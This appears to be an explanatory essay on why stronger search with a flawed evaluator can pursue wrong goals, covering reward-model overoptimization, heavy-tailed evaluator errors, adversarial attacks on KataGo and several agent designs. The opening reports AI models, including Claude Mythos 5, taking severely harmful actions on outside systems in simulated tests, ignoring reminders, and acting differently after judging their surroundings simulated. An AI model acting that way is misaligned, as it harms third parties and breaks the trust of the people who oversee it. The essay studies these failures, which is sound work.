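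Neither reading explains all the results. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% after the model had taken three more turns. The model could apply the instruction, but its own recent activity soon outweighed it. That looks more like the failure to turn knowledge into action that Okcu and colleagues describe than a settled preference for harm. Anthropic also found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

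The incidents are therefore a limited example of skill generalizing further than values. The models kept pursuing the goal their testers had given them, but without the restraint they should have shown outside a simulation. More training may help. A version of Mythos 5 that had practised on more tasks where the right choice was to accept failure showed less biased reasoning. In simulated versions of the incidents, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because the surroundings really were simulated, these tests can't establish how the models would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

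## What happens when a stronger search is given a flawed evaluator?

A search that considers more plans finds higher-scoring ones. Whether those plans are also better depends on how the scores relate to true value, and a simple model separates the main cases.

Suppose a search compares n independent plans and takes the one with the highest score. Scores and true values are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Each plan's true value then equals ρ times its score, plus a random amount that averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. Picking the highest score leaves that random amount at its average, so the chosen plan has an expected true value of

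ρ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen plan, m(n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| True value if ρ = 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| True value if ρ = −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.25 | −1.62 |

A correlation of 0.71 arises when the evaluator's score is the true value plus an equal amount of random noise. The chosen plan is then worse than its score suggests, and the shortfall grows from 0.45 to 0.95 as the search widens, but more search still helps. A negative correlation can arise when a proxy that rose with the true value in training moves opposite to it elsewhere. For the delivery robot that values the scanner's beep, beeps and deliveries went together in training. In a depot full of scanners, the plans with the most beeps may leave the least time for deliveries. If so, a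 search over 1,000 plans does about twice as much harm as a search over ten.

To tell a noisy evaluator from a wrong goal, a developer has to check whether true results get better or worse as the search gets stronger. Disappointing plans alone aren't enough evidence, because both problems produce them.

The same arithmetic applies to Ngo and colleagues' warning that a better world model can worsen goal misgeneralization if the reward model is biased. A planner scores the outcomes it predicts. Let c be the correlation between a plan's score and the score the same evaluator would give to the real outcome. If the prediction errors are otherwise unrelated to true value, the chosen plan has an expected true value of c × ρ × m(n). With 1,000 plans, a better world model that raises c from 0.4 to 0.9 increases this value from 0.92 to 2.06 when ρ is 0.71, but lowers it from −0.65 to −1.46 when ρ is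 −0.5.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Real evaluators can be right about ordinary options and wrong about strange ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing against a flawed evaluator, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on this model's choices between pairs of answers, optimized a policy's answers against a smaller model, and scored the results with the large one. As optimization increased, true quality, as measured by the large model, rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimization.

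In the simplest version, called best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks one. The gain in true quality closely followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, β sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise, and both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 answers with a gain of 1.00. The gain falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000, and disappears at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

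Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because ρ × m(n) never turns downward when ρ is positive. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. In the worked example, this would mean that ρ starts positive and turns negative as the search reaches answers less like the training data.

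Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood optimization better. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not overoptimize more, and its true quality peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, though a policy that writes better answers is not necessarily better at finding a reward model's flaws, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their measurements also leave out any difference between what people want and the large reward model used to measure true quality.

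*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model, its true reward first rises and then falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward roughly follows d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning law also fits methods that train no separate reward model, although another simple curve fits about as well. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the decline.

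The rise and fall is one of four patterns described in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). True quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the worked example, it rises throughout when ρ is fixed at 0.71 and falls from the start when ρ is fixed at −0.5.

More recent work adds the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, liken optimizing a reward model to picking among normal draws with noisy feedback, much as in the worked example. They prove that the gain in true value can't exceed

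σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. For the best of 1,000 answers, K is about 5.9 and the first limit is 3.44σ, just above the 3.24 in the table. Beyond a certain point, a wider search can't raise this ceiling because the comparisons contain too little information about which answer is best. The theorem limits the gain but does not by itself predict a fall.

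Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of comparison data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and far more slowly than M or √M. In some settings log M fitted equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

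### Rare but enormous errors

An evaluator can be almost perfect and still fail under a strong search. Suppose it scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right, but the remaining one triggers a bug that adds a huge random amount to its score. If the search picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, that plan is worth 1.52 on average, and with 100 plans the average rises to 2.27. With 1,000 plans, the search usually finds one that triggers the bug, and the average drops to 1.19, compared with 2.29 for the merely noisy evaluator. With 10,000 plans, the average is practically zero, the same as picking a plan at random.

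Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high expected score but are no more useful than the starting policy. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization can raise true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

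The usual precaution of keeping a policy close to its original behaviour also fails when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy has a 1 in t² chance of producing an answer whose score is more than t points too high. A new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, so its expected score is about 10 points higher. Because it behaves as before nearly all the time, its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08 when t is 1,000 and about 0.00015 when t is a million. By comparison, picking the best of ten ordinary answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.4.

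Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. If a policy used the best such sequence 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are encouraging for the two models, but they don't guarantee that true value will keep rising, because the proof of that requires errors that are independent of true value. The researchers doubt that this condition holds in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer itself. They also expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

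### Can looking further ahead make choices worse?

A search can also get stronger by looking further ahead. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and others discovered artificial games in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. Their programs used minimax search, which applies the evaluator only to the furthest positions it reaches and assumes that each player will choose their best move.

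Suppose all five moves in a position lose, and the evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at random. The evaluator wrongly rates the position a win 10% of the time when applied to it directly. If the program looks one move ahead and takes the best of the five results, it rates the position a win whenever any of them is misjudged, which happens 41% of the time. Neighbouring positions in most real games have similar values, which limits this increase in error. Later work by Nau and colleagues found the effect strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct scores. It was uncommon in real games but appeared in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah.

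Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found the same effect in a simple form of the search that MuZero uses. They generated games in which every position is a certain win or loss. A player in a winning position has at least one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses it with a probability called the critical rate. They compared the program's choices after ten search passes with those after up to 100,000. When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse choices under every setting they tried. At 0.9 it did so under only some settings, and at 0.5 it almost never did.

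They also prove that a critical rate of 1 can cause the effect even with a perfect evaluator, if the search explores too evenly. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of the positions below each move. Far enough down, the positions below a good move and below a blunder contain nearly the same share of wins, so averaging no longer distinguishes the two moves, even though each score is correct.

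Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled have critical rates above 0.9, but they leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search gets worse with depth in any real game. Their result complicates the rough test that deeper search removes errors in a progress estimate. A search that reaches the end of the game will remove them, but one that stops earlier may make them worse. MuZero's collapse under breadth-first search also suggests this.

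### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human when it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search passes per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used 1 million passes, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

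The attacker is otherwise so weak that it loses to human amateurs. KataGo's evaluator typically gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), attributes the flaw to a lack of training data. KataGo learns from games against itself, in which rings are rare, and its understanding of ordinary fights between groups of stones doesn't carry over to rings well enough. Search can help only when it reaches positions that the evaluator judges correctly, and with a ring these may not appear until just before the capture. A different trick gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, but the developer points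 out that search fixes this one more easily, because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs to KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first added positions with rings to KataGo's regular training. The second trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against the repaired programs.

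| Program | Search passes per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different attacker, so the rates can't be used to rank the repairs. Every repair left the program open to some form of the ring attack. The first repair stopped the original attacker completely, and after nine rounds KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but neither defence worked well against new variants. The repairs did make attacks harder to find. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 passes, but in only 4% at 4,096.

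A later network design did better on a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), combined KataGo's usual layers with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. They did not train a new attacker against their network in this test, and new attackers defeated the earlier repairs.

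These losses are capability failures, because the rules of Go define winning and KataGo misjudges only its progress toward it. They are still relevant to systems that learn the wrong goal. The attacker's training was a search for situations that KataGo's evaluator misjudges, and it found them even though KataGo's judgement is excellent in ordinary games. A planner that optimizes a learned success criterion similarly searches for situations that its own evaluator misjudges.

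### Can a more cautious search avoid the harm?

The most common precaution is to limit how far a policy may move from its original behaviour, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve true quality at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Such a limit can stop a search before true quality starts to fall, but finding that point requires some measure of true quality.

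The bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the allowed divergence grow with log(pM). In their model, p also represents how informative the comparisons for some prompts are about others. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the data support a gain of up to 3.9σ. In an unfamiliar domain, where the evaluator's training data apply less, p might be only 0.001%. That would lower the limit to about 1.5σ, so a strong search could safely achieve less there.

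Developers can also collect fresh human feedback as the policy changes. If they divide the same total movement d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the law for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining can't recover what the search loses to ordinary noise, and each further round adds less than the one before.

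A third approach is to penalize uncertainty about individual plans, which is more selective than holding the whole policy back. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When an answer is unusual, the prediction tends to be poor, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score:

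cautious score = r − λ × (prediction error)².

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers per question. On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With a penalty added, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

The small network had trained only on that kind of problem, so two other sets of questions tested how well it generalized. On harder maths, accuracy with the network still fell from 12.3% to 10.1%. On a varied set of reasoning puzzles, it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, though the reward model alone did much worse, dropping from 17.3% to 1.7%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better than either method on both sets, reaching 22.1% on the puzzles with 512 answers.

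Favoring typical answers is reasonable when the policy is often right, but a planner in a new domain may need an unusual plan. Yu and colleagues criticize strict limits on divergence for ruling out some unfamiliar answers that are better, and a heavy enough penalty on unusual plans would do the same. A lighter penalty depends on the learned network that measures unfamiliarity, and the search can exploit that network too. Checking the evaluator's confidence would not have prevented KataGo's losses, because KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning in positions it was about to lose.

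## Which combinations of search and evaluator does the argument cover?

Soares and Yudkowsky predict one particular failure, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Many flawed planners fail in some other way. KataGo's search still aims at a win when KataGo falls for a ring attack, and MuZero simply plays badly in mazes of an unfamiliar type. The delivery robot that values the beep of the customer's scanner would be a true example, but only if six conditions hold:

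1. *Separation.* The robot's skill at planning doesn't depend on its success criterion being right.
2. *Gap.* Training taught it to find routes in a wider range of situations than those in which it learned what counts as success.
3. *Consistency.* In a new situation, its criterion still ranks outcomes in a stable order.
4. *Competence.* Its world model and progress estimates still work well enough there for it to carry out a plan.
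5. *Reach.* Its planning leads to outcomes that the criterion scores wrongly.
6. *Persistence.* Nothing corrects the criterion while the robot is in use.

If any of these were missing, the robot would fail differently or not at all. Without separation, a robot that confused beeps with deliveries would also drive badly. Without a gap, it would have met beeps without deliveries in training and learned the difference. With an inconsistent criterion, it might chase beeps in one street and parcels in the next, undoing its own work. Without competence, it would get lost, and without reach, it would never find a place where beeps occur without deliveries. If its owner noticed the missing parcels on the first morning and retrained it, the wrong goal would have little time to cause harm.

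Search and evaluation can generalize to different degrees even when both are learned from the same data. CoinRun's training levels, for example, varied the obstacles but never the coin's position.

If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 26%. But they are unlikely to be independent. A better world model improves competence and extends reach, and a developer who gives a system more autonomy extends its reach and makes correction rarer. Several of the conditions may therefore fail together in weak systems and hold together in strong ones.

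### Does a capable agent plan toward one criterion?

Consistency is easiest to picture in a planner with a single success criterion. Supporters of *shard theory*, a view of how trained agents come to have values, doubt that capable agents have to work this way. They describe values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. One might send the robot to a customer's door when it is carrying a parcel, and another might send it to a charger when its battery is low.

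They also warn developers against building agents that want good evaluations of their plans. Suppose one robot wants an inspector to rate its plans highly, and another wants parcels to reach customers. The first robot gains from any plan that misleads the inspector into giving a high rating, so searching more thoroughly for good plans also means searching more thoroughly for the inspector's blind spots. Its makers would have to ensure that the inspector is right about every plan the robot could think of. The second robot has no reason to look for plans that would fool it, because it can predict that they would deliver nothing. It may still fool itself by accident, but it doesn't need to judge every conceivable plan correctly, because its desire for deliveries also affects which plans it considers.

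Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty into training. If the trainers rewarded beeps by mistake, the robot will have an influence that favours beeps, and that influence will steer its planning just as effectively. The process that produces its plans may already favour beeps, so considering three plans instead of a billion doesn't by itself make the robot safe. The robot will also guard only against what its own criterion counts as a mistake, and a beep without a delivery isn't one. Even a robot that wants deliveries has to decide whether leaving parcels in a bin at the end of the street counts as delivering them, and the saving over thousands of parcels a day would give it a reason to decide that it does.

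As critics point out, an agent guided by many influences can still learn a wrong one. Shard theory may offer a way to avoid overoptimization, but it does not prevent goal misgeneralization.

Separate influences may also merge as an agent becomes more capable. If the robot keeps turning back to charge when it has almost reached the door, it delivers fewer parcels and wastes power. A single rule for balancing deliveries against charging would serve both influences better, so an agent that can modify itself has a reason to adopt one. Some supporters of shard theory accept this, and expect the agent to pick a rule whose foreseeable results fit its present influences. That rule might still not suit the agent's makers. Competition with other systems might push the agent to merge its influences before it understands the consequences.

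Experiments have given conflicting results on how unified language models' preferences already are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models chose more decisively between outcomes and had fewer circular preferences, with the rate falling below 1% in the largest models. A *utility function*, which gives every outcome a single number, also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

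A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail to predict new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 statements from the earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions of each statement. In an invented example, a better version of "a drug relieves the symptoms of a disease" might be "a drug cures the disease". The model under test then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. It passed a comparison if improving the statement never lowered how often the model chose it.

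| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the full-size model did worse than Mini with or without reasoning. The test counts a single small dip across the seven versions as a failure, yet a model that rejects a statement every time, however good the statement becomes, passes. Both studies rely on choices between hypothetical outcomes, which may not reflect the criterion that guides a model's actions.

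If reasoning makes preferences more consistent, a model may pursue a wrong criterion most effectively when it plans at length. However, Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models' errors more random, which is evidence against this. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers could use their test as a training signal, because nobody can trust an agent whose values can't be predicted from one choice to the next. That would help if the values were acceptable, but if they were slightly wrong, greater consistency would make the agent better at pursuing them.

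### Can a developer give the search a new goal?

If search and criterion are separate enough, a developer might be able to replace a wrong goal directly. John Wentworth calls this retargeting the search in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The developer uses interpretability tools to find the network's internal concept of a good target, such as what the user intends, then finds the search process and rewires it to aim at that concept.

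The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and has developed a general search that can work toward many different goals. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects to the first assumption, arguing that a network may well have concepts that correspond to what we care about, but that they could be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects that developers would have to write the target in the network's own terms instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the rewiring during training while the search is still forming. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

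Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* disputed the assumption about search at length. One pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of the work is deciding which ones. The shortcuts used to decide this often serve only one goal. The chess engine Stockfish searches quickly because it has learned to recognize positions that lead to a win. A developer who gave it a goal about its number of pawns would have to replace those shortcuts, along with its tables of solved endgames.

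Wentworth answered that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. A* search, a standard way of finding routes, first explores the places with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining. In a maze, the search can get h by pretending that the walls don't exist. If the exit is 3 squares east and 4 squares north, the straight-line distance is 5, and no real route is shorter. The same trick works for any destination in any maze. Wentworth also points to people, who can plan a party one week and ship books abroad the next. He grants that they run on habit most of the time.

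The commenter accepted that a search that breaks problems into smaller ones and calls itself on each could be retargeted at the top level, but expected real systems to depend heavily on their training domains. MuZero's results support this, since its search worked poorly where its learned estimates were poor. The language model that got better at software engineering after training on office work is some evidence for Wentworth's view.

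Developers can retarget a search if it is separable, and Wentworth suggests that a system may not be very dangerous if its search isn't. But retargeting needs much more separation than the argument about wrong goals does, so a system could be impossible to retarget and still pursue the wrong goal skillfully. Retargeting requires a search that can serve a goal it has never served before, while the argument requires only that skill survive where the learned goal and the intended one differ. If all the robot's shortcuts developed for collecting beeps, a developer might be unable to redirect them to deliveries, and the robot would still be good at collecting beeps.

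### How do lookahead and breadth interact?

Reach depends on how far the search looks and on how widely the criterion is correct. Suppose the robot chooses among three actions at each step and compares every plan of k steps, so that it compares 3ᵏ plans. A share q of these plans exploit an error in the evaluator and outscore every honest plan. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that the search finds at least one is

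1 − (1 − q)^(3ᵏ).

Let a narrow evaluator have an exploitable error in 1 plan in 10,000, and a broad one in 1 plan in 10 million.

| | Shallow search (5 steps, 243 plans) | Deep search (12 steps, 531,441 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow evaluator | 2.4% | Almost 100% |
| Broad evaluator | 0.002% | 5.2% |

A deep search with a narrow evaluator is the only combination that almost always goes wrong. A broad evaluator protects against this only up to a certain depth. Making the evaluator r times less prone to exploitable errors lets the search look only log r / log 3 steps further at the same risk. A thousandfold improvement therefore allows about six more steps, and at 18 steps the broad evaluator also fails almost every time.

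Real searches don't compare every plan. This lowers the risk if they ignore strange plans, but raises it if they use the flawed evaluator to decide where to look. Real errors also tend to cluster. In the model where the chosen plan is worth ρ × m(n) on average, a stronger search does more harm only where the score and true value have become negatively correlated.

Shallow search is less protective than the table suggests. A robot that looks only two streets ahead can still cross a city to reach a depot full of scanners if its progress estimates rise with every street it passes. Limited lookahead makes it harder to discover outcomes that the estimates don't already reflect, but the robot can still pursue those they do. A shallow search with a narrow evaluator will more often get lost in an unfamiliar place, because its progress estimates usually fail there too. With a broad evaluator, the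 main weakness of shallow search is that it misses good plans that take many steps to produce results.

A broad evaluator can still be wrong. It might recognize approval in every country and every line of work, and so rank outcomes consistently almost everywhere, but rank them by what pleases people rather than what is good for them. A deep search using this evaluator would achieve a wrong goal on a larger scale than one using a narrow evaluator could.

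Existing experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Gao and colleagues varied both the number of answers a search considers and the size of the reward model, and larger reward models withstood the search better. In Go, more search made one repaired version of KataGo much harder to beat, because its success criterion was right and only its progress estimates were wrong. Apparently nobody has varied both a planner's lookahead and the breadth of its success criterion in the same experiment.

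### Six designs

The table applies the conditions to six kinds of system. A condition counts as doubtful if it depends on details that vary between systems of the same kind.

| Design | Conditions likely to hold | Conditions doubtful or absent | Failure to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with an evaluator trained on one narrow task | Separation, persistence | Gap, consistency, competence, reach | Incompetence | Strong, from games |
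| Planner that receives its goal as an input | Separation, consistency | Gap, competence, reach, persistence | Incompetence, or a badly stated goal | Moderate |
| Network whose lookahead and shortcuts were trained together | Persistence | Separation, gap, consistency, competence, reach | None specific | Detailed, from a few small networks |
| Planner with a fixed pretrained evaluator | Separation, reach, persistence | Gap, consistency, competence | Overoptimization | Strong |
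| Language model that plans and judges with shared representations | Competence, reach | Separation, gap, consistency, persistence | None specific | Plentiful but mixed |
| Agent that updates its evaluator from its own experience | Separation, gap, competence, reach | Consistency, persistence | A wrong goal | Mostly argument |

MuZero is the standard example of a planner with a narrow evaluator. Its policy, world model and value estimate all learn from one game, so they tend to fail in the same situations, which leaves the system incompetent there. The forecast changes if a developer attaches a narrow evaluator to a planner with much broader skill, such as a reward model fitted to one company's customer ratings attached to a planner whose world model covers the whole economy. Gap, competence and reach would all be likely. Of all the combinations that exist or that developers could easily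 build, this one fits the argument best. The flight-booking assistant, which learned Alice's taste from two past bookings, is a small-scale example of this combination.

When a system is given its goal as an input, the part of the criterion it learns is how to interpret goals. DeepMind's XLand agents trained on many different goals, so there was little gap between how far their search skill and their ability to interpret goals generalized, as long as a new goal came in the same form. When a goal comes in another form, the system may misread it, or the person stating it may leave out something important. A wrong goal is less persistent because whoever stated it can usually restate it.

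Such planners also fail by accepting goals they can't achieve, like the imagined targets that Zhao studied, some of which are permanently out of reach and others only temporarily. A common training method, *hindsight relabelling*, treats a situation the agent happened to reach as though it had been the goal, so the relabelled data alone contain no examples of impossible goals. A planner that can't recognize impossible goals acts erratically when it pursues one. This erratic behaviour is a capability failure, although an observer could easily mistake it for a strange preference.

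The Sokoban network is the best-understood example of lookahead and shortcuts that formed together. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the activity that stores its plans also works somewhat like a value estimate, and the weights that extend a plan also encode where each push moves a box, which is part of a world model. A developer could probably change which squares count as targets, but the network has no separate evaluator to replace, and this machinery could not be used for a goal unrelated to moving things along paths.

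*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* nevertheless counts the network as a mesa-optimizer, with an objective of its own. Whether the network has a criterion at all depends on how strictly one defines "criterion". Networks of this general type have failed through incompetence, as when the Sokoban plan faded on a large board, and while acting skilfully, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Leela's chess network had a sound lookahead and a sound value estimate, but habit overrode both, so its failure fits neither description. Knowing only that a system has this design therefore tells us little about how it will fail.

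A fixed pretrained evaluator reverses the usual gap, because the evaluator may have learned from broader data than the planner. It also satisfies persistence by definition. The expected failure is overoptimization, which experiments have repeatedly found with language models and reward models. Supporters of shard theory object to this design most, since the planner gains from every mistake the evaluator makes. Limiting the search would not remove a wrong goal that comes from a consistent bias in the evaluator. If the evaluator ranks freedom above friendship in every case, as its base model's pretraining may lead it to, even a weak search will follow that preference.

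In a language model, the same network proposes plans, predicts their results and judges them, but its skill and values can still separate. Training on insecure code changed models' conduct on unrelated questions without removing their general abilities, and Claude Mythos 5 could still hack capably when it failed to show the restraint it should have. The preferences that Ajayi and colleagues tested are evidence against consistency, as is the model that acted against its own judgement in some scenarios and followed it in others. Persistence varies, because a developer can retrain a model between versions, but there may be nobody to correct it during a task that runs for 30 hours. At most, the evidence supports a mixture of failures whose proportions depend on the later training.

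Soares and Yudkowsky mainly have the last design in mind, an agent that learns from its own work. Such an agent keeps its skills current, and as Byrnes argues, its inventions create situations that its training didn't cover. The agent can also update its evaluator, which seems to offer a remedy. Byrnes observes that mathematicians get better at sensing which ideas are sound and important by thinking about mathematics, even with no outside check. He compares this sense to an internal version of the score that guides a network's training.

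Updating of this kind can improve an agent's beliefs and plans, but Bushnaq's argument about self-repair still applies to its success criterion, because the agent can check that criterion only against the values it already has. The robot could spend years refining its sense of a good beep, and its criterion would become more precise and consistent without getting any closer to measuring deliveries.

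How much this matters depends on how much outside correction remains. Suppose the agent's own updates add d points of error to its criterion in each round, and people then remove a share h of the total. The error settles where

e = (1 − h)(e + d), which gives e = d(1 − h)/h.

If drift adds one point of error per round, the error levels off at 9 points when people correct 10% of it each round, and at 99 points when they correct 1%. The formula assumes that people can recognize the error, which becomes harder as the agent moves into fields they don't understand. So h, the fraction they correct, is likely to shrink just as the agent becomes most useful.

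There is little direct evidence about this design. The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues studied corrected itself through further learning, but only because its reward was correct and the trees could grow back. An agent that scores its own work lacks these safeguards unless its developers provide them.
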